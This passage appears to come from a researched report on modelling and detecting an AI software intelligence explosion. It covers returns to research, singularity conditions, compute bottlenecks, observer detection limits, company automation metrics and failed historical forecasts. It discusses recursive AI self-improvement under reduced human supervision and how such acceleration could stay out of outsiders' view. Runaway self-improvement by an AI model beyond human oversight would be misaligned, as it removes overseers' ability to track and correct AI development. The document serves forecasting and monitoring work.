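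A λ of 1.40 is surprising. Ord notes that λ is normally at most 1 in Jones's equation, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. A laboratory that hired a second team as good as its first would usually get less than twice as much done, but a λ of 1.40 implies that it would get 2.64 times as much.

A high λ is easier to believe if it describes the effect of better software, which may supply better researchers as well as more of them. Suppose doubling A yields twice as many AI researchers, each of whom does twice as much. Labour then quadruples. Even if duplication means that progress rises only with labour to the power 0.7, the growth rate is multiplied by 4^0.7, which is again 2.64. An exponent of 1.40 on software quality is therefore compatible with diminishing returns to extra workers of the same kind.

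A λ of 1.40 is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' example if we apply it directly to labour. They say that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. If labour rose a thousandfold, a λ of 1.40 would immediately make progress almost 16,000 times faster. Their example instead begins with a doubling every 4.5 months, which is less than twice the recent pace that Genewein and colleagues describe, a threefold improvement each year. Either λ is much smaller when labour increases this much, or something other than labour limits progress.

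### How much the answer depends on ε

The time to reach infinity, T* = 1/(εg), is very sensitive to ε when ε is small. A growth rate that would double the software in 4.5 months if it stayed constant is g = 0.154 a month. With ε = 0.39, the software level in the equation becomes infinite after 16.7 months. (The earlier figure of 19 months is higher because it was calculated with a first doubling of the full 4.5 months. Here growth speeds up from the first day, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months.) With ε = 0.1, it takes 65 months to become infinite, and with ε at or below zero it never does.

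According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of r with a 90 per cent interval from 0.727 to 2.094. The table shows the equation's results at both ends of that interval and at some values in between, with β fixed at 1.01.

| r | ε | Time until software is 512 times better | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.094 | 1.10 | 5.9 months | 5.9 months |
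| 1.386 | 0.39 | 15 months | 16.7 months |
| 1.099 | 0.10 | 30 months | 65 months |
| 1 | 0 | 40.5 months | Never |
| 0.727 | −0.28 | 108 months | Never |

The time to a large finite improvement changes smoothly as r passes 1, even though the last column changes abruptly there. A 512-fold improvement takes two and a half years if r is 1.1 and a little under three and a half if r is 1. Whether r is slightly above or below 1 therefore makes an enormous difference to the equation's distant future but a modest one to its first few years. The timing is still very uncertain, because the interval for r allows anything from six months to nine years for a 512-fold improvement.

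The two other inputs also matter. All the times in the table are proportional to the starting doubling time. If software quality initially improves by a factor of three a year, the starting doubling time is about 7.6 months, and with ε = 0.39 the time to infinity increases from 16.7 months to 28.

The value of r also doesn't determine ε by itself, because ε = β(r − 1). Suppose a sceptic accepts that r is 1.386 but insists that λ cannot exceed 1. Then β must be 0.72 and ε is 0.28, so growth becomes infinite at 23 months. A forecaster can therefore tell from r whether growth speeds up, but needs λ and β separately to calculate when it becomes infinite.

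### Measuring r

Researchers estimate r from the history of a field, and the basic method is simple if progress and research effort have both grown steadily. The growth rate of A is c · A^(−β) · E^λ, which stays constant only if the rise in E exactly offsets the rise in A. In that case, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale.

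Suppose that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year. If research effort doubles each year, r is log 3/log 2, or 1.58. If effort triples, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 0.79. Two people who agree on how fast the software has improved could therefore disagree about whether an explosion is possible because they counted the researchers differently.

Research effort is hard to measure. For language models, the number of published papers on natural language processing can serve as a proxy. This gives more weight to researchers who publish more, but it leaves out ideas from other areas of AI, and companies now keep much of their work secret. Research output is also hard to measure, because software that needs less computing power for one task may not need less for another.

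AI companies have hired more researchers and bought more computing power for experiments over the same years, so it is also hard to tell from the historical record which of the two produced the progress. If computing power accounted for much of it, the usual calculation overestimates labour's contribution. This error matters for predicting a software explosion, because labour would multiply while the supply of chips might not.

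Researchers can also estimate only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth. A field in which λ is 1.4 and β is 1.01 would look the same as one in which λ is 0.7 and β is about half as large, although the model would reach infinity after 17 months in the first case and 33 months in the second. To estimate each exponent separately, researchers need data from periods when effort rose or fell unusually sharply, or a further assumption.

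Dong reports central estimates of r from about 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. All are above 1, which is some evidence that an explosion is possible. But the estimates are for human researchers, over the range of software quality already reached. For an explosion, r would have to stay above 1 for AI researchers as they moved far beyond that range, and Chan and colleagues note that physical limits must eventually push r below 1.

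More historical data of the same kind would not remove these difficulties. Li and colleagues say the modelling builds on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who called for experiments in the title of their article. For example, a company could give similar teams the same computing power but different amounts of AI labour, then compare their progress. This would test returns at today's level of software but not at a level hundreds of times higher.

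An equation that fits the past well can still fail soon afterwards. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this type to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth had been speeding up for centuries, but its percentage rate peaked later in the 1960s and then fell, as people in one country after another chose to have fewer children.

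### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so each slight gain in the software immediately helps produce the next. In practice, someone has to train, test and install a better system before it can do any research. Ord calls the length of one full cycle of improvement the generation time and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

He first distinguishes growth that is faster than exponential from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. In the usual equation, dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), the first always leads to the second. But if dA/dt = A · log A, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential, yet A remains finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number because they learned a little from one another. Such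 cases are rare among continuous equations, and a small amount of duplicated work would rule this one out.

If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each one raises A by a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large those amounts are. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for a singularity. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A eventually passes every level. If the total is infinite, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. If A has an upper bound, more generations will never take it past that bound.

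The size of the improvements hardly matters to this result. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite total, so there is no singularity. In another, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. These times have a finite total and A still grows without limit, so there is a singularity.

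But a person who lived through these two processes would find the first far more dramatic. If A starts at 1, the first process exceeds a 600-digit number after four generations, or about two years. The second takes five years to get from 1 to about 6, and it reaches infinity after a century. Whether an equation has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast things will change in the period people care about.

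Li and colleagues reach a similar result by assuming that research labour depends on the quality of the software a fixed time earlier, because improvements take that long to deploy. Any such delay, however short, stops their equation from reaching infinity, no matter how high r is. With a three-month delay and the central estimates, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The number of digits in A therefore doubles roughly twice a year, which is still much faster than exponential growth.

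Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI agent might rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves, because that software is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

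A forecast that ignores the shortest possible generation time can be accurate for years before it fails. Suppose the first generation takes 26 weeks, each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and each makes the software 10 per cent better. The generation times add up to 260 weeks, so in the equation the software becomes infinitely good after five years. If no generation can take less than a week, the software follows the equation only until week 250, when the generation time reaches that limit. From then on it improves by 10 per cent a week, or about 140-fold a year, and never becomes infinitely good.

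Ord suggests that a real explosion might go through phases like these. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over the research, the time between generations falls from human timescales towards machine timescales, and progress becomes super-exponential. Once that time can fall no further, progress is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the software approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

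The growth equation doesn't show where that ceiling is, but Ord lists several limits that could set it. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and could not predict every chaotic process. The solar system has only one star's worth of energy. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Missing training data could leave a system weak in some areas, or the first AI in the chain could have a flaw that stops progress early. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and a forecaster should not assume that the resulting system would be close to perfect.

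An explosion could still be fast and dangerous. Ord notes that if AI only sped up the existing trend tenfold, people would face a decade of progress every year.

### Improvements that arrive at random

The calculations so far give a single date for each set of numbers, but nobody can predict when researchers will have their next good idea. Li and colleagues keep the growth equation's average behaviour but let improvements arrive at random, to see how widely the date could vary even if a forecaster knew ε and g exactly.

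In this model, each improvement multiplies A by the same factor. The wait for the next improvement is random, like the wait for a radioactive atom to decay, so a long wait doesn't make the improvement any more likely to come soon. The average wait is proportional to A^(−ε), so better software finds improvements faster. With ε = 0.39 and the same starting growth rate as before, the time until A reaches infinity depends on the size of the improvements.

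| Size of each improvement | Average time | 5–95 per cent range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10 per cent | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7 per cent |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14 per cent |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20 per cent |

The total time is easier to predict if progress consists of many 1 per cent improvements, because early and late ones nearly cancel out. If progress comes in doublings, a few waits account for most of the total time, so a slow first discovery is enough to make the whole explosion late. The first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, with about a 14 per cent chance of taking more than nine.

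This is a more precise version of the idea that many small improvements are easier to forecast than a few large ones. But the size of a typical improvement is a free choice in the model. Li and colleagues say it has no direct counterpart in data, and grouping several small discoveries into one large one would change the pattern of waits as well as their length.

As the explosion approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in calendar time, but its uncertainty stays the same in proportion to the time remaining. When improvements are doublings, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the 5–95 per cent range is 2.1 to 7.1 times. If software is expected to double in about a month, the process will probably end in two to seven months. If it is expected to double in a week, the range is two to seven weeks. This is because each improvement speeds up everything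 that follows by the same factor, so the remainder of the process is always a smaller copy of the whole.

In this model, the explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, and randomness doesn't change that. This result assumes that improvements never stop and never make things worse. Li and colleagues also leave out shortages of computing power and data, and they describe their figures as illustrations rather than forecasts.

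Uncertainty about r has a much larger effect than random timing. Li and colleagues show this by choosing a probability distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.727 to 2.094 and gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, an explosion is certain in the growth equation, and the median wait is 17.3 months. But there is a 15 per cent chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7 per cent chance that it exceeds ten, and the average wait is infinite.

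The average is infinite because of values of r just above 1. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. There is a one-in-two chance that ε is between 0.2 and 0.4, where the wait is 16 to 32 months, and a one-in-four chance that it is between 0.1 and 0.2, where the waits are twice as long. Each successive range is half as wide and half as likely, but its waits are twice as long, so every range adds about 11 months to the average. There are infinitely many ranges, so the average is infinite.

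A forecaster who gives an average date on this model is therefore making a mistake. She can still give a median, or the chance of an explosion within two years, because neither is affected by the problem. The very long waits are also the least believable part of the calculation, which assumes that computing power and ε stay constant. Neither is likely to do so for decades.

### Bottlenecks

One objection is that if computing power stays fixed, AI researchers would soon have too few chips to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing the computers that a thousand would use may spend most of their time waiting for results. In the standard equation, progress depends only on labour and on how hard ideas are to find, so the equation leaves out this shortage.

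*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines the objection with a formula that economists use when production needs two inputs. If L is research labour, K is computing power and the two matter equally, research output is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, both inputs are essential, and with K fixed, more labour can raise output only up to a limit.

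That ceiling depends heavily on ρ. Suppose L and K both start at 1. If ρ is −0.2, a hundred times as much labour gives 6 times the output, a million times as much gives about 24 times, and the ceiling is 32. If ρ is −1, the ceiling is 2, so even unlimited labour could only double the speed of research. A sceptic therefore has to show that computing power is a strong bottleneck, not only that it is a bottleneck, because research that ran 32 times as fast would still fit a decade of work into about four months.

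Progress might not stay that fast. Once extra labour stops helping, software quality grows as it would with a fixed number of researchers. With β at 1.01, each doubling would then take about twice as long as the last, so the initial burst of progress would slow down unless the companies added more chips.

One reply to the sceptic is that better software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If the company can train a model of a given ability with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments. K then grows with A, and the ceiling rises. This works only if experiments don't have to grow along with the largest training runs, and Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether they do.

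Another reply is that a more intelligent researcher needs fewer experiments, because she can predict some results in advance, notice failed runs early and design one test to answer several questions. This is plausible, but past data can't show how much experimentation a superhuman researcher could avoid, or how soon she would find no more to cut. The data come from companies that employed more people of ordinary ability, and nobody has yet employed researchers much more capable than any person.

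Tasks that AI cannot do are another kind of bottleneck. Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the effect of AI on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose a project has ten equally long steps that must be done in order. If AI does nine of them instantly and people do the tenth at their usual speed, the project goes only ten times faster. The growth equation assumes full automation, so it cannot be used to predict progress while people still do any of the steps.

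### Doubts about the loop itself

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects more generally that the case for such rapid growth rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". He argues that leading philosophical defences of the idea, including Chalmers's, do not overcome the reasons for scepticism.

Thorstad's complaint is strong against Chalmers, whose argument needs returns to hold up over many generations but includes no measurement of them. The recent modelling partly answers it by expressing the assumption as a number, r, and comparing it with data. But the interval for r includes values well below 1, and the data cover neither AI researchers nor software far better than today's. The growth assumptions are therefore still undersupported. This gives equal reason to doubt confident forecasts for and against an explosion, since nobody has shown whether r is above or below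 1.

The remaining doubt is whether the feedback loop is as strong as the equation requires. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*, Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and partly indirect, and do not claim that an explosion is inevitable.

AI systems do a growing amount of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of AI agents' running time for every human working day. But a forecaster cannot put either figure into the growth equation. A day of an agent's running time may produce much more or much less than a day of a person's work. A company may also give its AI systems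 the tasks that are easiest to hand over, so that the share they complete rises much faster than the pace of research. OpenAI notes that it had more computing power over the same period, and that human direction and bottlenecks still mattered. Its figures are therefore compatible with r either above or below 1.

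## Could observers tell that one had begun?

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if the number is below one. In the first few weeks, an epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.05 looks much like one with 0.95. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the start of a self-amplifying loop in similar terms. The loop's reproduction number depends on the same two effects as the returns parameter r, the gain to later research and the added difficulty. The loop takes off when the gain outweighs the difficulty, whatever level of intelligence the machines have reached, so no single achievement by a machine would mark the start.

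Observers also disagree about what to look for. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two researchers point out that people have defined "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower idea, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds people or computing power. Progress could be very fast without meeting this definition if companies hired staff and bought chips quickly enough.

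Observers can tell from records of past progress that it has become much faster. They will find it harder to show from those records that AI is the cause, and harder still to show how long the speed-up will last.

### What part of a growth curve can reveal

A growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date if the times it takes to climb from each level of ability to the next add up to a finite total. Any stretch that people have measured took a finite time, so whether the total is finite depends entirely on the levels they have not reached yet. Returns could be weak over the measured stretch and strong afterwards, or the reverse. Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless the observer makes strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

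He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Someone who knew only the standard growth equation would expect it to reach infinity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would stay finite at every date, though after a year it would be about 310 times its starting level. Observers could therefore recognize an explosion in the ordinary sense, where years of advances arrive within months, without knowing whether the curve had a singularity.

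Ord still treats returns above 1 as some evidence for a singularity and returns below 1 as some evidence against. He adds that measurements of intelligence are rough, and that tiny differences decide the outcome near the borderline.

The choice of scale, which troubled Chalmers, matters here too. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. On that measure, they have improved exponentially. A singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

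Some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose a system fails at random, on average once every 10 hours of work, and engineers improve it until it fails once every 1,000 hours. Its time between failures rises a hundredfold, but its success rate on one-hour tasks rises only from 90 to 99.9 per cent. If it never failed, its time between failures would be infinite and its success rate would be 100 per cent.

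Ord thinks METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, behaves somewhat like this. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. In the example above, the horizon would rise from about 7 hours to about 700. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

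### An observer who sees every improvement

Li and colleagues use their model, in which improvements arrive at random, to ask how soon an observer could detect acceleration under nearly ideal conditions. The observer knows the average rate at the start and sees exactly when each improvement arrives. She also knows that the rate either stays the same or rises by a particular amount with each improvement. She must decide which is happening after a preset number of improvements, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

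Suppose each improvement makes the software 1 per cent better. Under the growth model's central estimates, each improvement then shortens the average wait for the next by only 0.39 per cent. A single wait is almost useless as evidence, because random variation is far larger than this. But the reductions accumulate, and by the hundredth improvement the average wait is about a third shorter than at the start. The evidence from each wait grows roughly with the square of the difference from the starting average, so the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. An observer needs 130 improvements to tell that an explosion has begun.

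| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until she decides | Time left before the model reaches infinity (5–95 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4–10.8 months |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4–6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9–2.8 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.1–0.6 months |

She therefore gets much more warning if progress comes in many small steps. After 130 improvements of 1 per cent, progress is only about 1.7 times as fast as at the start, compared with eleven times after nine doublings.

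Even an observer who is sure that an explosion is under way cannot predict exactly when it will end. If each improvement is a doubling, her best forecast of the end date moves later each day without an improvement and jumps earlier when one comes. Li and colleagues suggest that planners work from the current doubling time instead of a calendar date.

Suppose a response takes twelve months to prepare, and people want a 95 per cent chance of having it ready before the end. They would have to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the central example it is 4.5 months on the first day, so they would already be too late to reach 95 per cent. Starting that day would give them an 86 per cent chance, and the chance falls the longer they wait.

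### What real observers lack

A real observer has to estimate the starting rate from the same record. Li and colleagues expect that she would therefore need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved it. She also doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be, and however many improvements she waits for, some accelerations will be too weak to detect.

An observer doesn't know when the acceleration might have begun, so she will want to check repeatedly. If she tests fresh data each month, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, she has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is happening.

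Improvements are also hard to count. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later, three manuscripts were withdrawn after someone found a sign error. Someone counting the discoveries could have justified 722, 719 or 372, and some of the remaining results might also turn out to be wrong. Observers of AI research have the same difficulty counting experiments and model releases.

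Outsiders may not see the improvements. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reasons were that a release would help competitors and that a company might gain more by using its limited computing power for its own research. Others thought the need for revenue would force companies to release such systems. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so their views may not be typical. But if the seventeen are right, public releases will become a worse guide to progress as it speeds up.

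Real observers may have one advantage over the ideal observer, who sees only when improvements arrive. People inside a company can also find out how the improvements were made, including how much of the work AI systems did.

### What people measure at the end of 2026

The table lists some of the main measures, including the company figures on AI research given earlier. Most of the others were collected by Cunningham and colleagues and by Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

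| Measure | Recent figure | Who supplies the data |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent time horizon | Doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025 | METR |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that its systems lead | 26 per cent in August 2026 | Anthropic |
| AI agents' running time per human workday at OpenAI | 3.1 days in mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
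| Productivity gain that workers report from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers, and about 4 times at Anthropic | The workers themselves |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold | Outside researchers |

An outside evaluator measures the time horizon, which has been doubling faster than before. AI's help with research could be one reason, but companies were also buying more computing power. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 per cent of the horizon's growth and computing power for the rest. On that estimate, better algorithms alone would have doubled the horizon only about every 285 days.

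METR's test also has an upper limit. Ord notes that its tasks take people at most 16 hours, and that METR says the current version cannot estimate longer horizons. In an explosion, systems would soon exceed the range the test can measure.

Anthropic measured how much research its systems lead by dividing its model research and development into 378 task categories. It weighted each category by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI has automated it. Tadepalli points out that the company published only the overall shares, not the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders cannot check the result. Even a reliable share would not show how fast research is progressing, because if r is below 1, progress can slow down while AI does all the work.

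Lines of code have the same weakness as agents' running time, because a company's agents could write twice as much code and achieve the same result. Workers' estimates of their own productivity are closer to what an observer wants to know, but people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the reported gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

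### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues use reports of this kind to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many tests. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.

They calculate that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. A doubling of efficiency would then make research almost twice as productive, which is roughly what it takes to keep up the pace if r is 1. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive, which is too little to sustain an acceleration. They think the effect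 has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

This conclusion depends heavily on r. Tadepalli lists published central estimates of r, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. If r were 1.89, the threshold would be a gain of about 8 per cent per point, and the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9 per cent. The comparison is rough because the estimates may not all count research effort in the same way. Still, the 9 per cent figure is based on workers' own reports and is too uncertain to show that the threshold is far off.

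A company could get better evidence from its accounts. If it spends its research budget efficiently, the share spent on running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one extra index point is worth as much as roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If half the budget went on AI researchers, a point would add about 7.5 to 15 per cent to total research effort. The threshold is about 15 per cent, so at that level of spending the loop could become self-sustaining only on the highest estimate.

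Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share for any company. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking a similar figure, the share of research spending that goes to capital, along with how researchers divide their time. They argue that tests of what AI systems can do may not reflect how much research the systems automate.

### Telling an explosion from fast steady growth

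Tadepalli's model helps show which measurements would be most useful. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold back progress. If only capability improves, companies have to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

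Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. That figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are too uncertain and the model leaves out some obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. The result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate the strength of the loop now, while Tadepalli asks whether progress at recent rates could eventually sustain an explosion.

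The runs suggest that the speed of efficiency progress would be useful to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

Knowing the exact growth rate of METR's time horizon would remove almost none of the uncertainty. People already know that rate fairly well, and capability was the weaker of the two conditions in only a fifth of the runs. Someone could therefore track AI's growing abilities closely through the time horizon alone and still learn little about whether an explosion is likely.

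Efficiency is much harder to measure. The estimates in the table differ partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. Outsiders also don't know how much computing power companies have used to train their models since 2024. Tadepalli thinks the relevant figure for predicting an explosion is the computing power needed to run a model at a given level of performance. The main estimate of this figure comes from a few openly available models over a short period, and those models may not be typical of the systems companies use for their own research.

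Even an accurate measure of efficiency would not by itself show that an intelligence explosion had begun, since efficiency could improve faster just because companies put more into research. Staff at the leading companies has recently grown by a factor of two to three each year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. The evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be stronger if efficiency kept improving at an increasing rate after staff and computing power stopped growing. A chip shortage could provide such a test by accident.

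As a cheaper substitute for controlled experiments on research teams, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Generation time would be another useful measure. Ord proposes that governments consider requiring companies to report how long they take to train each new model, including both the main training run and the later reinforcement learning. If that time stopped falling, the super-exponential phase would probably be ending. But companies can also shorten a training run by using more chips, so observers would also need to know how much computing power it used.

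Almost all of these data would have to come from the companies, which have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors and play it down to regulators. Independent evaluators can test a finished model, but they cannot tell from its scores how much of the research was done by AI or how much computing power the research took.

People who look for an intelligence explosion in its wider effects might notice it late. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI systems could rapidly get better at optimizing AI research without improving as quickly at other valuable work. Economic statistics might then look normal while progress inside AI companies was accelerating.

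## How well have forecasts of advanced AI done?

Anyone can check a forecast once its date arrives, including people without inside information from an AI company. Several well-known dates forecast for runaway growth or superhuman machines have passed.

### The population that should have become infinite

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot gave the most exact of these dates in 1960. Their equation for world population reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population that day was a little over 8 billion.

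They had 24 population estimates to work from. If τ is the number of years left before the critical date, their formula is

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960 a doubling took about 30 years. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), under this formula it would have taken five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. This pattern corresponds to an ε of about 1 in the growth equation for AI software.

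SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) describes the theory behind the curve. Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, but von Foerster and his students argued that because people can communicate and join forces, a larger human population might solve its problems better and grow even faster.

The exact day was von Foerster's birthday, chosen as a joke, according to the population biologist Joel Cohen in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years, but the forecast fails even at the late end of that range. With the critical date moved to 2032, the same formula gives about 23 billion people in 2024, compared with the United Nations' estimate of 8.2 billion.

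The forecast's failure is harder to date, because the growth rate and the total population fell below the predicted values at different times. Growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The formula implied only about 1.6 per cent for that year. By the mid-1970s growth was slower than predicted, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. Because the population had at first grown faster than predicted, the total did not fall below the forecast until about 1993. In 1990, 27 years after growth had peaked, someone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was doing well.

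Until then, the curve had consistently beaten conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

Later researchers kept the curve but moved its date, and repeated changes of this kind can keep such a forecast alive for a long time after the data disagree with it. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the date at 2052, plus or minus ten years. *Hominid evolution* (2010), which also used a later date than the original, reported that no significant deviation from the curve was yet clearly observable. By then the 1960 formula overestimated the population by about 4 billion people. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in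 Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that a curve of this type with a critical date of 2030 fits the data from 1700 to 2000, but that the population has since fallen below it. He now expects the population to peak in 2030 rather than grow to infinity.

Cohen complains that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation left this out, but in the article von Foerster said only what would happen if growth continued as before, and he urged people to halve the birth rate. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. His conditional claim may therefore have been right, but anyone who treated it as a forecast of 2026 was wrong.

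### Good's and Vinge's dates

Good gave 1978 as a tentative date for an ultraintelligent machine and thought one more likely than not by the end of the century, but none had been built by either date. He was not unusually rash, since the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, but the wording makes the prediction hard to score. If someone builds a superhuman machine in 2029 using chips much like those of 2023, Vinge's defenders could say that the means existed by 2023. He also gave a window of 2005 to 2030 for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which has not yet ended.

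Vinge said that a levelling-off of hardware performance would be a sign he was wrong, and this has not happened. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. This supports his forecast, but it is not evidence of whether anyone will write the necessary software.

A list of failed dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because as long as no superhuman machine exists, every expired forecast of one will have failed, whether the machine is a year away or impossible. A failed forecast should still lower confidence in the optimistic view behind it, but one failure cannot settle the matter. Suppose someone in 1965 thought it equally plausible that the machine had a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2000 and that it had no chance of arriving by then. When 2000 passed without the machine, the probability she gave the first view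 should have fallen from 50 to 29 per cent.

### Experts and amateurs

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year, then compared experts' predictions with non-experts' and older predictions with newer ones.

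Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts'. More than a third of all predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were writing, and the predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala argued that the similarity between experts and non-experts was to be expected, because people develop reliable expert judgement when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and nobody had ever received feedback on a date for human-level AI.

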